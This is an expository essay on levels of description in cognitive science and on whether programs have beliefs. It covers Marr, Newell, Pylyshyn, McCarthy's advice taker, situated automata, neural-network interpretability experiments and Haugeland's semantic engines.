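Two other researchers proposed levels at about the same time as Newell: David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, and Zenon Pylyshyn, a Canadian psychologist who held that the mind is literally a kind of computer. *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* (Varma, 2014) finds their schemes strikingly similar to Newell's. But Marr's top level describes a task, which even a cash register can perform without knowing or wanting anything, while Newell's and Pylyshyn's top levels describe a system that knows and wants things.

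### Marr's cash register

Marr thought that brain scientists paid too much attention to single nerve cells. Even if they found the hypothetical cell that fires only when a person sees their grandmother, they would not know why or how the brain had produced it. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his book *Vision* (1982), Marr used a supermarket cash register to explain what was missing.

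His top level, the *computational theory*, covers what a machine computes and why. The register adds prices, and it adds them instead of multiplying them because shoppers expect the bill to follow certain rules:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase doesn't change its price.
- The order of the goods doesn't affect the total.
- Sorting the goods into two piles doesn't affect it either.
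- Buying something and then returning it costs nothing.

These four rules, which Marr said define addition, also fit other operations when taken as laws of algebra. A shop could charge the cube root of a³ + b³ for two items priced a and b and obey all four, though a three-dollar item and a four-dollar item would then cost about $4.50 together. To guarantee addition, the shop needs another rule, such as one that each item adds the same amount to every bill. Marr's method still works, because the theorist looks for enough rules to leave only one possible computation.

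At the middle level, the theorist chooses a representation and an algorithm. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, XXXVII or, in binary, 100101. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in ordinary digits, and powers of two in binary. With ordinary digits, the register's algorithm can be to add the right-hand column first and carry. The bottom level is the physical machinery that carries out the algorithm. A child adding with a pencil may use the same algorithm as the register's wires.

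None of this mentions beliefs. Marr did ask for "the goal of the computation", but he meant the purpose the computation serves, which in this case belongs to the shop.

### The witness who has dialled 9 and 1

In his book *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Pylyshyn described a car that swerves to avoid a pedestrian and hits a pole. The pedestrian runs to a telephone box and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows the American emergency number expects him to dial another 1. Stevan Harnad (1996), in *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, an email discussion with a student, explains that a purely physical description would treat the scene like a shot in billiards and leave out that the man wants help and knows how to get it. If someone had told him beforehand that the crash was a rehearsal for a television show, he would have seen the same crash but behaved differently.

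In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn gave a more everyday example. Psychologists recruit volunteers with a poster offering money for taking part at a certain time. The wording and layout hardly matter, because any sentence with the same meaning would bring people in. Endlessly many sentences have that meaning, and they have nothing physical in common. So the regularity "people who learn they will be paid tend to turn up" can be stated only in terms of what the sentences mean and what people want.

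Pylyshyn distinguished three levels. The semantic level covers what a system represents, including its beliefs and goals. The symbolic level consists of the codes that carry this content and the rules for changing them. The physical level is the brain or the circuits. Each level has its own regularities. For example, alcohol slows people's reactions for biological reasons, whatever they believe about it.

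### What a mind can't help doing

What people do depends on what they know and on the fixed abilities of their minds, which Pylyshyn called the *functional architecture*. In a computer, this consists of the basic operations and ways of storing information available to its programs. A calculator may get the last digit of an answer wrong because its registers hold only so many digits. A calculator with quite different circuits but registers of the same size could make the same error, so the error isn't simply a fact about hardware.

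People can easily mistake an effect of knowledge for an effect of architecture. Pylyshyn imagined a box that emits electrical pulses. A double pulse normally comes before a single one, but the order reverses after a certain longer pattern. Nobody could explain this from the wiring alone, because the box is sending English words in Morse code and the order follows the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box switched to German, this regularity would disappear without any change to the wiring.

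In his 1980 article *Computation and cognition*, which shares its title with his later book, Pylyshyn proposed a test for whether a process belongs to the functional architecture. A process is *cognitively penetrable* if a person's beliefs or goals can influence it. The functional architecture must be impenetrable, so a process that changes sensibly when someone's beliefs change isn't part of it.

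Pylyshyn applied the test to mental images. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn had asked people to memorise a map, picture it, focus on one place and press a button when they could "see" another. They took longer when the places were further apart, and many researchers concluded that mental images are laid out in something like space. Pylyshyn's group asked people to imagine a light going off at one place and coming on at another, and found that distance made no difference. He concluded that Kosslyn's subjects had taken longer because they knew how long it takes to scan a real map and were imagining scanning one. The result is good evidence that distance needn't slow people down, but weaker evidence about what happens when they do scan an image, because the task with the lights didn't require scanning.

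Vision is harder to influence. A drawing of a wire cube seems to flip between two positions, even to a viewer certain that it is flat ink. In *Is vision continuous with cognition?* (1999), Pylyshyn argued that visual perception is impenetrable, which other researchers dispute. Both he and Marr used drawings like this one. Marr explained the flipping by the fact that vision has to recover depth from a flat image, and this image fits two solid shapes equally well. Pylyshyn pointed out that if people see one edge as nearer, they see certain other edges as nearer too, whether the edges are drawn as lines or dots. He stated this regularity in terms of how people represent the edges, so his semantic level covers more than beliefs and rational choices.

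### One route planner, three schemes

Suppose a program directs a driver from the station to the hospital. The route over the bridge takes seven minutes and the ring road takes eleven, so it recommends the bridge.

In Marr's scheme, the top level covers the program's task and why it is the right one. The task is to take a map with travel times, a starting point and a destination, and produce the route with the shortest total time. This is the right task because the times of successive stretches add up and drivers want to arrive early. The middle level covers how the program does this. It might store each road as two junctions and a number of minutes, and use an algorithm that Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, which repeatedly extends the quickest partial route found so far. The bottom level is the phone's circuits.

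In Newell's scheme, the program is an agent that knows the travel times, has the goal of getting the driver to the hospital quickly, and can recommend various routes. It picks the bridge because it knows that the bridge serves its goal. Below that are the symbol level, with its lists of roads, and several levels of hardware. Pylyshyn's top level is nearly the same, in that the program represents the bridge route as quicker and has the goal of finding the quickest one. But he would also ask which of the program's behavior comes from its architecture. If the program avoids the bridge after a report that the bridge is closed, that depends on what it represents, whereas its inability to handle journeys of more than 255 minutes comes from the size of its memory cells, which is part of its architecture.

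The schemes also differ in how they describe mistakes. Suppose the bridge has closed but the program's map still shows it as open. For Newell and Pylyshyn, the program makes a rational choice based on false information. In Marr's terms, it correctly computes the quickest route on its map, but the designer's assumption that the map matches the roads no longer holds.

| | Marr | Newell | Pylyshyn |
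|---|---|---|---|
| **What is at the top level?** | A task and the reasons why it is the right one | An agent's knowledge, goals and possible actions | What the system represents, including its beliefs and goals |
| **Does it assume rationality?** | No. The computation must suit its purpose, but the system needn't choose it for a reason. | Yes. Rationality is the level's law of behaviour. | Yes, when beliefs and goals explain actions. Some regularities of perception don't need it. |
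| **Is the level real?** | Marr presents it as a level of understanding and doesn't claim more. | Yes. It exists whether or not anyone uses it. | Yes. Intelligent systems really are organised at these levels. |

### Do missed generalisations justify talk of belief?

All three argued that people who look only at the lower levels miss generalizations. For example, someone who knew only how a mechanical till and an electronic one are built wouldn't see that both add. This is a strong argument for a higher level of description, but it doesn't show that the higher level needs mental terms, because "adds" isn't a mental term.

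Pylyshyn's examples come closer to showing this. The witness's behaviour depends on what he wants and what he thinks is happening, and it changes appropriately with anything that alters his view, such as a word from the film crew or the sight of a camera. A theory that covers all these cases needs states that have content and combine with goals to produce actions, and we ordinarily call such states beliefs. Pylyshyn said that some representations count as beliefs because they enter into rational inferences.

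By that standard, the route planner has at most a weak claim. LibreTexts' *The Cognitive Vocabulary* objects that the semantic level may not be separate from the symbolic one in computer models, because the models get sensible results only by following formal rules. A programmer could say "if the bridge's entry is marked CLOSED, the program skips it" without mentioning beliefs. Pylyshyn could answer that another planner might delete the bridge from its list, and a third might give it a travel time of a million minutes. "Planners that take the bridge to be closed avoid it" covers all three, while no single statement about their codes does. That is a good reason to describe the programs by content, but "record" would do as well as "belief" here, as it would for the time-sharing system's quota.

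### Loose levels and rival algorithms

The levels are not fully independent. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) called his four levels "nearly independent", and in *Vision* he described three levels as only loosely coupled. Nerve cells have far more connections than the parts of a conventional computer, so brains suit algorithms that do many things at once. The hardware can even affect the task. A phone that has to answer within a second may return a fairly quick route instead of the quickest, so "finds the quickest route" does not describe exactly what it computes.

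Varma replies that levels can constrain one another without one replacing another. This seems right, since we can see why a till should add without knowing about transistors. But when a system takes short cuts, inferring its task from its behaviour is risky, because a slightly slow route could result from a different goal or from too little time.

Another objection is that many algorithms compute the same function, so a theorist may know what a system does but not how. Pylyshyn agreed that matching a person's answers isn't enough, and wanted models that reach them in the same way. He thought timing could help. In 1966, the psychologist Saul Sternberg had people memorise a few digits and then say whether a new digit was among them. Each extra digit on the list added about the same amount of time, so they seemed to be checking the digits one by one. If they had stopped at a match, they would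 have checked only about half the list on average when the digit was there, so each extra digit would have added half as much time as when it wasn't. It added the same time in both cases, which suggests that they checked the whole list every time.

Varma reports mathematical results showing that models with opposite mechanisms, such as one that works step by step and one that does everything at once, can produce identical timings and errors. So behaviour alone may never show which mechanism is at work. Cooper and Peebles (2015) doubt that working upwards from the brain will do much better, because it is hard to infer what nerve cells are for from their activity. This uncertainty is a problem for claims that a program thinks the way a person does. It is less of a problem for ascribing beliefs, since Newell and Pylyshyn both allowed the same knowledge to be encoded in different ways.

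### Heaviness and temperature

Talk of beliefs might also be useful but false, like the navigators' picture of the stars as points on a sphere. Harnad compares explanations by beliefs and wants with the old explanation that things fall because of their heaviness, which made sense to people but was wrong. An explanation should also predict and, ideally, identify a mechanism. Some philosophers expect brain science to replace talk of beliefs altogether.

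Varma's example of temperature points the other way. Physicists explained temperature by the motion of molecules, but people kept talking about it. Physicists could show *why* the laws of temperature hold, given how molecules behave, but there was no such account for heaviness as the old theory understood it. Good predictions alone therefore don't guarantee that beliefs will survive as temperature did. Someone also has to explain how physical states can regularly produce behaviour that fits their content. Pylyshyn thought that computers proved this possible, since their circuits obey physical laws and yet a program can work out a diagnosis from what it represents about a patient's symptoms. He was right that it is possible, but computers don't show that people work this way.

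### Levels for language models

Marr's scheme is now the most useful of the three for organising research on neural networks. Hamrick and Mohamed applied it to machine learning in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020), and Ku, Campbell and colleagues applied it to language models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025).

At the top level, researchers start from the task that developers first train a model on, which is to predict the next piece of text. This suggests that a model will do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even if that shouldn't matter. GPT-4, a 2023 model, showed this pattern when counting the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when there were 30 letters but only 17 per cent of the time when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. Newer models may count correctly, but the example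 shows how much a researcher can predict from the task without mentioning beliefs.

At the middle level, Ku and colleagues borrow methods from psychology. When researchers asked GPT-4 outright whether women are poor managers, it answered cautiously. But when they asked it to match words with "Julia" or "Ben", it often gave Julia "home" and "wedding" and Ben "office" and "salary". Ku and colleagues call this an association, which is a better word than "belief" because a link between "Julia" and "home" isn't true or false. At the bottom level, researchers change a network's internal activity and see what happens to its answers, as Yang and colleagues did with word puzzles.

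Ku and colleagues come closest to needing the concept of belief when they discuss probabilities. The probabilities that something will and won't happen should add up to 1, but GPT-4's estimates systematically broke such rules, much as people's do. These are rules for degrees of belief, but Ku and colleagues write of "probability judgments" and don't say whether each one reflects a belief. They don't have to, because they are comparing answers with a standard. Smolin and Wilder did need something like belief, because they used a model's answers about a patient to predict its other answers and decisions about that patient.

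Pylyshyn's distinction between knowledge and architecture is harder to apply to language models. Programmers wrote the route planner's map and its search procedure separately, but training gives a language model both its information and its methods by adjusting the same weights. Ku and colleagues note that the distinction between algorithm and physical machinery is also less clear in neural networks. Pylyshyn's test may still be useful. Researchers could tell a model that every list length is equally likely and see whether it then counts 29 letters as well as 30. If it did, the original errors would look like the result of an expectation that information can correct. If it didn't, they would look more like a fixed limit of the model.

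## Must a program's beliefs be written down inside it?

The most direct way to give a program a belief is to store a sentence in it. McCarthy proposed such a program, the *advice taker*, in *Programs with Common Sense*, a paper for a November 1958 conference. It would store sentences in a formal language, infer new ones from them, and act whenever it inferred a command. The Logic Theorist also worked on formulas, but its methods for finding proofs were in its program code. McCarthy wanted to state as many of the advice taker's methods as possible in sentences.

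### A trip to the airport

McCarthy imagined sitting at his desk at home and wanting to get to the airport. Sentences such as at(I, desk) and want(at(I, airport)) express the problem. In English, the program's reasoning goes roughly like this:

| | Sentences |
|---|---|
| **Facts** | I am at the desk. The desk and the car are at home. Home and the airport are in the county. People can walk around the home and drive around the county. |
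| **Rules** | If I am at one thing and another is within walking range, I can walk to it. If I am at the car, I can drive to any place within driving range. After I go somewhere, I am there. |
| **Goal** | I want to be at the airport. |
| **Inferences** | I can walk to the car. Then I will be at the car, so I can drive to the airport. Then I will be at the airport. |
| **Action** | Walk from the desk to the car. |

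The last sentence is a command, do(go(desk, car, walking)), so the program obeys it.

If a program's beliefs are written down as sentences, people can read them and change them one at a time. If someone tells the program that the car is next door and that it can walk there, it will work out a new route without anyone changing its code. The teacher needs to know very little about how the program works or what it already believes. The order of the sentences hardly matters, so it is easy to add one later. McCarthy granted that a machine carries out commands faster and needs no previous knowledge to follow them, but he thought a program had to be capable of being told something before it could learn it. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could adjust how much weight it gave to various features of a position, but it couldn't discover an abstract principle of the game because it had no simple way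 to express one.

Changing one belief at a time is hard because other beliefs may have been inferred from it. Once the program has walked to the car, "I am at the desk" is false, and so are some of the sentences it inferred from that one, so there must be a way to find and remove them all.

McCarthy hadn't written the program yet. In the *Discussion of the Paper*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". McCarthy himself had admitted a large gap in how the program would choose its premises. The airport problem needs 16 premises, and a program that knew thousands of things would take too long if it drew inferences from all of them. He suggested filing sentences under the things they were about, but had only a sketch of how the program would search the files. He expected that any intelligence the program had would be in choosing the premises,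 since drawing the inferences was routine.

### Facts or procedures?

In the 1970s AI researchers argued about whether to store knowledge as sentences (*declarative* knowledge) or as procedures that use it (*procedural* knowledge). Winograd had written SHRDLU's word meanings as procedures. Goldstein and Papert similarly held, in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, that intelligence depends on using large amounts of varied knowledge procedurally rather than on a few general principles.

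Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, illustrates the difference with an appliance that won't start. A novice knows that an appliance won't start unless it's plugged in, and has to work out from this that she should check the plug. An expert just follows the rule "if it won't start, check the plug".

The expert's rule is quicker, but the novice can use her fact for other purposes. For example, she can work out that unplugging the food mixer will keep a child from starting it, and the expert's rule is no help with that. SHRDLU had the same limitation when it couldn't determine whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, although its procedures contained the answer.

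A program with thousands of facts can waste a lot of time on useless inferences. Levesque and Brachman later showed that the difficulty of working out whether one sentence follows from others depends on what kinds of sentence a system allows. The problem ranges from trivial to one that no program can solve in general.

In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) wanted larger units of knowledge that connected facts and procedures more closely. According to Cummins, everyone eventually agreed that the choice depended on what was convenient for the particular program, and the controversy "died for want of an issue". That was sensible for programmers, since even the advice taker needed a procedure for drawing inferences. But it left open whether a program that follows the expert's rule *believes* anything about plugs.

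### Smith's hypothesis

Brian Smith's doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), argued that people should analyse what a program's symbols stand for separately from the behaviour they produce, and then relate the two. In its prologue he stated the assumption behind programs like the advice taker. Rapaport (2004), in *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis*, reprints his wording. Smith's hypothesis is that any intelligent process in a machine contains structures that meet two conditions:

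- **They can be read.** Outside observers naturally take the structures to state what the process knows.
- **They do the work.** Whether or not anyone reads them that way, the structures play an essential part in causing the behaviour that shows this knowledge, and they do so through their form alone.

A sentence can be written inside a program without being one of the program's beliefs. Suppose a program for diagnosing faults contains the comment "An unplugged appliance won't start". Comments are notes for human readers and the computer skips them, so the program would behave in exactly the same way without this one. If containing a readable sentence were enough for believing it, a programmer could make the program believe a whole encyclopaedia by pasting it in as a comment.

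Now suppose that the program chooses its questions using ten thousand numbers, which an automatic procedure has adjusted until the diagnoses are correct. Changing the numbers changes the questions, but nobody can read the numbers as statements about plugs. If affecting a machine's behavior were enough to make something a piece of knowledge, every working part of every machine would count as one.

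### The queen that came out early

Dennett once heard a programmer say of a rival's chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually chase that queen around the board. Yet nothing equivalent to that sentence was written in the program. If the remark was literally true, a program can have a belief that isn't written down anywhere inside it.

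Cummins, who quotes the story, points out that searching the program's code wouldn't show whether the program ever stores the goal of bringing out its queen. The code might contain only a rule to bring out the highest-rated piece, and the program might then create and store the goal while running. But he also describes programs that would have the same habit without ever storing such a goal.

| How the program works | Why its queen comes out early |
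|---|---|
| It considers its weaker pieces first, and it gives high scores to aggressive moves. | Few early moves are aggressive, so it rejects them and goes on to the queen. |
| It uses poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. | Good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. |
| It carries out the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". | It does what the instruction requires. |

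If the queen comes out early because of the tactics, Cummins remarks, that is really the opponent's goal. If it comes out early because of an instruction, the programmer believed that it should, but Cummins denies that the program does. The program carries out the instruction much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. He thinks a belief has to be a representation that the system can use as a premise in its reasoning and check against evidence. The program can reason from its record of where the pieces stand, but not from its own instructions.

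Dennett could reply that the remark captures a real pattern in the program's play, which is all he asks of a belief. But a player who thought that queens should come out early would also recommend it to beginners, do it against weak opponents as well as strong ones, and perhaps give it up after losing enough queens. The program with poor tactics would not bring its queen out early against a weak opponent, and none of the three programs could be talked out of the habit. The programmer's remark described well how the program usually played, but it is weak evidence that the program believed anything about queens.

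In 1979 McCarthy wrote that Dennett seemed to credit chess programs with more than they had, though McCarthy's own belief predicate didn't require a machine to contain sentences either. He said the programs' beliefs almost always concerned particular positions, and that they believed almost no general propositions about chess, which explained many of their weaknesses. No program of the time could represent the belief that Black has a backward pawn (one that its neighbours have left behind) and that White may be able to cramp Black by putting pressure on it. To have that belief, a program would need rules for reaching it in the right positions and for using it to decide which moves to examine.

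### What nobody has thought of

Almost everyone believes that an elephant weighs more than a teapot, though few people have ever considered the question. Anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that "Paris is in France or pigs can fly", and any other sentence could replace the one about pigs. People have endlessly many such beliefs, so no memory could hold a separate sentence for each.

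The usual answer distinguishes *explicit* beliefs, which a system stores, from *tacit* beliefs, which it doesn't store but can derive. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, described this as the prevailing view in AI: a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing it or could derive one from other stored sentences. This explains the elephant example, since people have some idea of how big elephants and teapots are. But the definition needs a limit on how much work the derivation may take, as the example of the child learning chess showed. What a program believes then depends partly on how long it is allowed to think. McCarthy had restricted the advice taker to "immediate" consequences, without specifying exactly which consequences counted as immediate.

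The advice taker would use *modus ponens*, the rule of logic that lets one infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B". If this rule were only another sentence on the program's list, the program would need a second rule to tell it how to apply the first, then a third for the second, and so on without end. To avoid this regress, the program must at some point act in accordance with a rule without needing another to tell it how.

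McCarthy therefore distinguished using a law of logic from believing it. Many programs used modus ponens, but to believe it, a program would need sentences about sentences and the ability to reason about what it could do with new facts. Smith's hypothesis, as stated, can hold only if using a rule is a skill and not a piece of knowledge, because no program can store all its knowledge as sentences if that knowledge includes how to reason.

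### A circuit that knows the ground is wet

In the mid-1980s Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, at the research institute SRI in California, did without stored sentences in an approach they called *situated automata*. In *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (1986), they defined what a machine knows by the correlation between its state and the state of its environment. They avoided stored sentences because a robot has to react quickly, and deriving facts from such sentences and keeping them up to date often takes too long, as they explained in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (1990).

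Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, give the definition in a simple form. Write M(s) for the internal state of machine M when the whole world is in state s. Then:

M knows p in s if and only if p is true in every possible world state s′ where M(s′) = M(s).

In other words, the machine knows p if it could not be in its present state unless p were true.

*Rosenschein and Kaelbling – situated automata* (1994) reproduces an example of Kaelbling's. A programmer writes that whenever input bit 1 is on, it is raining; that whenever it is raining, the ground is wet; and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. She asks for an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet. A compiler called Ruler then designs a circuit with that property. If a second input bit comes on whenever the sun does, one memory cell would be enough:

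new cell = rain bit OR (old cell AND NOT sun bit)

When the cell is on, the ground is wet in every state the programmer has allowed for, so the circuit knows that it is wet. When the cell is off, the ground may be dry, or it may be wet because someone emptied a bucket over it, so the circuit doesn't know whether it is wet. Ruler does all the reasoning in advance, using the sentences about rain in the programmer's specification, and the finished circuit contains no sentences.

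Rosenschein and Kaelbling treated goals similarly. For an agent with a single overall goal N, having a further goal P means carrying the information that P implies N.

The definition is exact and doesn't require guessing how the machine works inside, but it ascribes knowledge very freely. A mathematical theorem is true in every possible state of the world, so by this definition a doorknob knows that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Fagin and colleagues point out that a machine can't use this kind of knowledge to answer questions. They regard it as a tool for the designer to reason about the system from outside. The designer's choice of which states of the world count as possible also affects what the machine knows.

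The definition doesn't allow false beliefs either. Suppose the rain sensor short-circuits on a dry day and turns the cell on. If the designer had counted this as possible, the circuit never knew that the ground was wet, even in a downpour. If she hadn't, the definition doesn't cover this case. Yet McCarthy wanted to ascribe beliefs to machines partly to describe such faults. Rosenschein and Michal Irani later developed a version in which a machine's state only makes a fact probable. This created a new difficulty, because a fact may be very probable given one component's state but very improbable given the states of the others.

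The wetness detector, a situated automaton, doesn't refute Smith's hypothesis. Its memory cell meets both conditions, because an observer can read it as "the ground is wet" and it causes whatever the machine does about wet ground. Smith also gave a stronger version, in which the structures are "of a roughly linguistic sort". The cell isn't like that, because no part of it stands for the ground or for being wet. But the hypothesis is about intelligent processes, and a wetness detector is hardly one, so it isn't a counterexample to the stronger version either.

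Vera and Simon made a related point about *situated action*, a movement whose supporters denied that intelligent systems are physical symbol systems. They argued that the movement's own examples were thoroughly symbolic, and where those systems were limited, they doubted that the systems could handle more complex tasks. Ruler's circuit has such a limitation. If the programmer buys a sprinkler, she has to write a new specification and compile a new circuit, whereas she could have told the advice taker about it.

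### Beliefs in a network's activity

A trained neural network contains no list of sentences, and nobody wrote down what it was supposed to know. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets researchers the goal of *thought logging*, a system that would take a full description of how a network works and keep a running list of its beliefs, goals and other attitudes. He distinguishes lasting beliefs, which a network would hold in its weights, from judgements active at a given moment, which would show up in its activations (the numbers it calculates as it runs). A log of the active judgements could be finite even if the network tacitly believes infinitely many things.

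Chalmers describes an experiment that tests both of Smith's conditions. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to read the position of the pieces from its activity. A probe could detect, for example, whether there was a black piece on e4. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a white piece there, the network chose moves that suited a white piece. So the pattern could be read, and it helped determine the network's moves. Reading alone would have been much weaker evidence, because a probe may detect something that only coincides with the truth, as Herrmann and Levinstein found.

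Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) tried to change a single belief. They found a middle layer of the language model GPT-J that was especially important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and adjusted it until the model answered "Rome". The model then also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, much as the advice taker might if one of its sentences were corrected. But when the prompt was "Rome has a tower called", the altered model didn't answer "the Eiffel Tower", whereas the advice taker could have used the sentence at(EiffelTower, Rome) in both directions. The researchers had changed something closer to the expert's rule about plugs, which works for one kind of question and doesn't help with others.

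In 2024, researchers at Anthropic looked for concepts in the activity of Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe that activity using 34 million units, with only about 100 active at a time. Just under half the units seemed to have a meaning people could understand, though Claude itself did the interpreting. One unit responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude kept talking about the bridge.

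A concept isn't yet a belief, however. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be something the model believes, wants or merely supposes. Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) made some progress on identifying how a model combines concepts. In a small artificial world, they used one probe to find people's names, another to find countries, and a third to match names with countries. This let them read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method works only for the few kinds of fact that the researchers chose in advance, and it doesn't identify goals.

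Chalmers argues that a system can have beliefs without a language of thought, and the Othello network is evidence for this. Its record of the board guides its play, and researchers showed this without finding anything like a sentence in the network. The Eiffel Tower experiment shows a possible drawback of storing a fact in a form unlike a sentence.

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so they have readable sentences to work from, as the advice taker would have had. Chalmers warns that these sentences often misstate the model's reasons and omit much of what happens inside it. If researchers can change a sentence without affecting the answer, the model isn't relying on that sentence, just as a program doesn't rely on the comments in its code.

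## Does meaning come free with correct symbol manipulation?

The sentences in McCarthy's advice taker could affect its behaviour only through their form. The program would match at(I, desk) against a rule by comparing symbols, and it would reach the same plan if every symbol were replaced with a different squiggle. Yet the plan makes sense as a way of getting to the airport. Haugeland (1981) explained in *Semantic engines* how a machine that follows only formal rules can keep making sense. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether such a machine's symbols really mean anything.

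### Pegs, dominoes and formulas

Haugeland compares a *formal system* to a game, defined by its tokens, starting position and legal moves. In peg solitaire, the tokens are 32 pegs on a board with 33 holes. The only legal move is to jump one peg over another into an empty hole and remove the peg that was jumped. The colour of the pegs makes no difference to the game, nor do outside conditions such as the weather.

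The same game can look completely different. Haugeland imagined a version of peg solitaire played with 33 dominoes in two baskets. The player may move certain groups of three dominoes, each to the opposite basket. Each domino corresponds to a hole in the board, and its basket shows whether the hole has a peg. Every legal move therefore matches a jump, and a solution to one game is a solution to the other.

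Logic and algebra are formal systems too. Their tokens are formulas, and a move adds a new formula to those already written. But people can also give these tokens an *interpretation*, a systematic specification of what they all mean. Under an interpretation, a formula can be true or false.

### How a machine can stick to the truth

Suppose a program's only rule is modus ponens, which the advice taker would also have used. Given "R > W" and "R", the program adds "W" by comparing the shapes of the symbols.

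We can now read R as "it is raining", W as "the ground is wet" and > as "if … then". In standard logic, an "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if "R > W" and "R" are both true, "W" must be true. This holds whatever sentences replace R and W, so the rule is *truth-preserving*, meaning that it produces only true formulas from true ones. If the starting formulas are true, every formula the program adds is also true, because the rule derives each one from formulas that are already true.

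Logicians call the form of symbols syntax and their meaning semantics. Haugeland summed up the result in a motto: "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". He used Dennett's term *semantic engine* for a machine that handles the syntax automatically and has an interpretation under which it consistently makes sense.

The idea removed an old obstacle to explaining thought. People who reason well seem to be guided by what their thoughts mean. But if something in the head has to read the thoughts to apply the rules of reasoning to them, it is a little person whose own thinking needs explaining. A semantic engine avoids this problem because nothing in it has to read the symbols.

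Haugeland pointed out that the motto's guarantee covers only truth, which isn't enough outside logic and mathematics. Someone who is asked for the capital of Illinois and replies that two plus seven is nine has said something true but made no sense, while "Chicago" is false but much more sensible. If a robot's camera adds the same token whenever a rabbit runs past, "flaming giraffe" is probably a bad interpretation of that token. Nobody had rules that preserve good sense the way the rules of logic preserve truth, so for a program like SAM the motto was only a hope. Haugeland thought this lack of rules was one of the deepest challenges the field faced.

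### More than one good reading

Haugeland imagined finding a machine that prints strings of digits and arithmetical signs. The strings are gibberish when read in the usual way, so perhaps they are in code. Here are three of its outputs under two possible codes.

| Output | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|
| =5=1÷ | 9÷9=8 | 1+1=2 |
| +1−5940 | 5=6÷3×4 | 5=4+7−6 |
| 84−1×5= | 2×6=7÷9 | 8−4=3+1 |

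There are over a trillion ways to shuffle the meanings of the fifteen symbols, and hardly any of them make the outputs true. The second code does, and it also lets an observer predict what the machine will print. If an output begins 7401, which means "9 − 6 =" in this code, the next symbol should be ×, which stands for three. Haugeland concluded that such an interpretation isn't arbitrary, because it connects the symbols with the numbers well enough to support inferences in both directions.

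That is a good argument against the idea that any reading is as good as any other, but it doesn't show that only one reading is good. Douglas Hofstadter's pq-system, from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), is a simple example with two good readings. The lecture notes *Perlen der Informatik I* give its rules. Its only symbols are p, q and the hyphen.

- **Axioms:** every string of the form xp-qx-, where x is any row of hyphens.
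- **Rule:** from a string xpyqz, produce xpy-qz-. (Here x, y and z are all rows of hyphens.)

If x is two hyphens, the axiom is the first string below. Applying the rule twice gives the other two.

| String | Read as addition | Read as subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| `--p-q---` | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 = 3 − 1 |
| `--p--q----` | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 = 4 − 2 |
| `--p---q-----` | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 = 5 − 3 |

On the addition reading, p means "plus" and q means "equals". On the subtraction reading, p means "equals" and q means "taken from", so the last string means "2 equals 3 taken from 5".

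Both readings work for every string the system can produce. If a, b and c are the numbers of hyphens in the three rows, then in an axiom b is 1 and c is a + 1, so a + b = c. The rule adds one hyphen to the second row and one to the third, so the equation still holds, because a + (b + 1) = c + 1. Whenever a + b = c, it is also true that a = c − b.

Both readings express the same fact about numbers, but p means "plus" in one and "equals" in the other, and the manipulation doesn't determine which it means. The strings don't have to be about numbers either. If each hyphen stands for a litre of water, the last string means that two litres poured together with three make five. Hofstadter also gave a reading in which p means "horse", q means "happy" and a hyphen means "apple", but it produces only nonsense. So correct manipulation rules out many interpretations but doesn't single out one of those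 that remain.

### Fodor and the procedural grandmother

*Procedural semantics* was the view that the meaning of a word is the procedure a machine carries out when it processes the word. SHRDLU's definitions were a leading example. Jerry Fodor attacked the view in a 1978 paper, *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother*. According to Dennett's *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991), the paper's target was AI in general and procedural semantics in particular.

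Fodor pointed out that turning English into machine instructions is translation. Suppose a computer converts "Did Lucy bring dessert?" into instructions to fetch the contents of one memory address and compare them with the contents of another. This doesn't explain what the English sentence is about unless we know what the instructions are about, and if they are about anything, they are about memory addresses. The computer could carry them out perfectly with no idea that the question was about Lucy. Fodor added that a program simulating a chess game and one simulating the Six-Day War might be translated into the same instructions. This is the same difficulty as with the pq-system, on a larger scale.

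SHRDLU's procedures ended in actions such as picking up a block, but the arm was simulated and the blocks were entries in the same memory. If Winograd had attached a real arm, the procedures would have reached real blocks, but the arm rather than the translation would have connected them to the world.

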